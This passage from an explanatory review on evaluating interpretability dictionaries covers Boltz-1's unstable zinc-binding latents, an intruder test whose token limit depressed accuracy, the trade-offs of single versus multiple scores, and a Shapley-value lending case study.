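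Some of the most interesting latents were meaningful but had low stability. Four responded to places where proteins bind zinc, and one responded to a particular histidine (an amino acid) in the active part of enzymes called kinases. Protein databases support the zinc interpretation. The four latents activated on known zinc sites 6 to 13 times as often as expected from how common such sites are among the same amino acids. Yet all five had a stability of only 0.21 to 0.41, below the cutoff of 0.5.

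Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in a language model often shared a subspace across seeds. Jedryszek and Crook checked the five latents for this and found an average overlap of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid latents. Five latents are too few to rule out a shared subspace, but they are enough to show the danger of discarding every unstable latent. The study also didn't remove the five latents and measure the effect on Boltz-1's predictions, so we don't know whether the model uses them.

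An early version of the intruder test would have hidden these findings. It limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, and accuracy was only 17% even on 20 latents known to respond to single amino acids. Raising the limit to 512 tokens increased accuracy to 97%. Without those 20 latents as a control, the researchers could not have told whether low accuracy came from a faulty test or an uninterpretable dictionary.

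### One score, several scores or a score for each purpose

One response to disagreement is to adopt a standard measure, as Kumar and Ahuja proposed with SURF, so that everyone can compare methods on the same scale. But absorption shows that optimising a single objective can have unwanted effects, and if several measures are combined into one number, the ranking can depend on how they are weighted. Suppose dictionary A scores 0.80 for probing and 0.30 for editing, and dictionary B scores 0.76 and 0.36. With equal weights, B ranks higher, by 0.56 to 0.55. If probing counts double, A ranks higher, by 0.633 to 0.627.

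Karvonen and colleagues prefer to report a range of measures. Readers can then see that Matryoshka does worse on reconstruction but better on other measures, which a single score would hide. They also recommend training each type at several levels of sparsity, because many measures change with sparsity and a difference in sparsity can be mistaken for a better design. But a long list of measures gives researchers many chances to find a flattering result. If two dictionaries were equally good and the eight measures were independent, one or the other would lead on at least six measures 29% of the time. A list also gives faulty measures the same standing as sound ones, as happened with TPP and SCR.

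Shanklin and colleagues would choose the measure by its intended use, and they illustrate this with a case study of lending. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, which divide among the factors the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law and its purpose favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, since the reasons given should show where the application fell short.

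Knowing the purpose isn't enough to decide how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each factor in the combination, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the combination would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. Ranking factors by how much the score changes when each one changes alone would fix this case. But like occlusion, it would overlook two problems that are each enough to trigger the same penalty, because correcting only one would leave the penalty in place.

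If a legal duty with a written purpose leaves the choice of measure open, the goal of "understanding the network" will leave it much more open. Choosing a measure by its intended use still works better than the alternatives when that use is specific. Someone who wants to detect a concept can compare latents with a linear classifier, and someone who wants to edit a fact can measure the edit's side effects. A developer who wants users to predict outputs should measure how accurate their predictions are, since the user studies found that confidence could fall while accuracy rose. Researchers have to choose the measure before they see the results, or they could justify whichever one favours their method.

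Other measures are worth reporting alongside the chosen one if they have passed a test with known answers. For someone searching Boltz-1 for biology, the obvious main measure would be how well latents match known binding sites. Low stability would then be a reason to check whether other runs find the same zinc latents, rather than to discard them.
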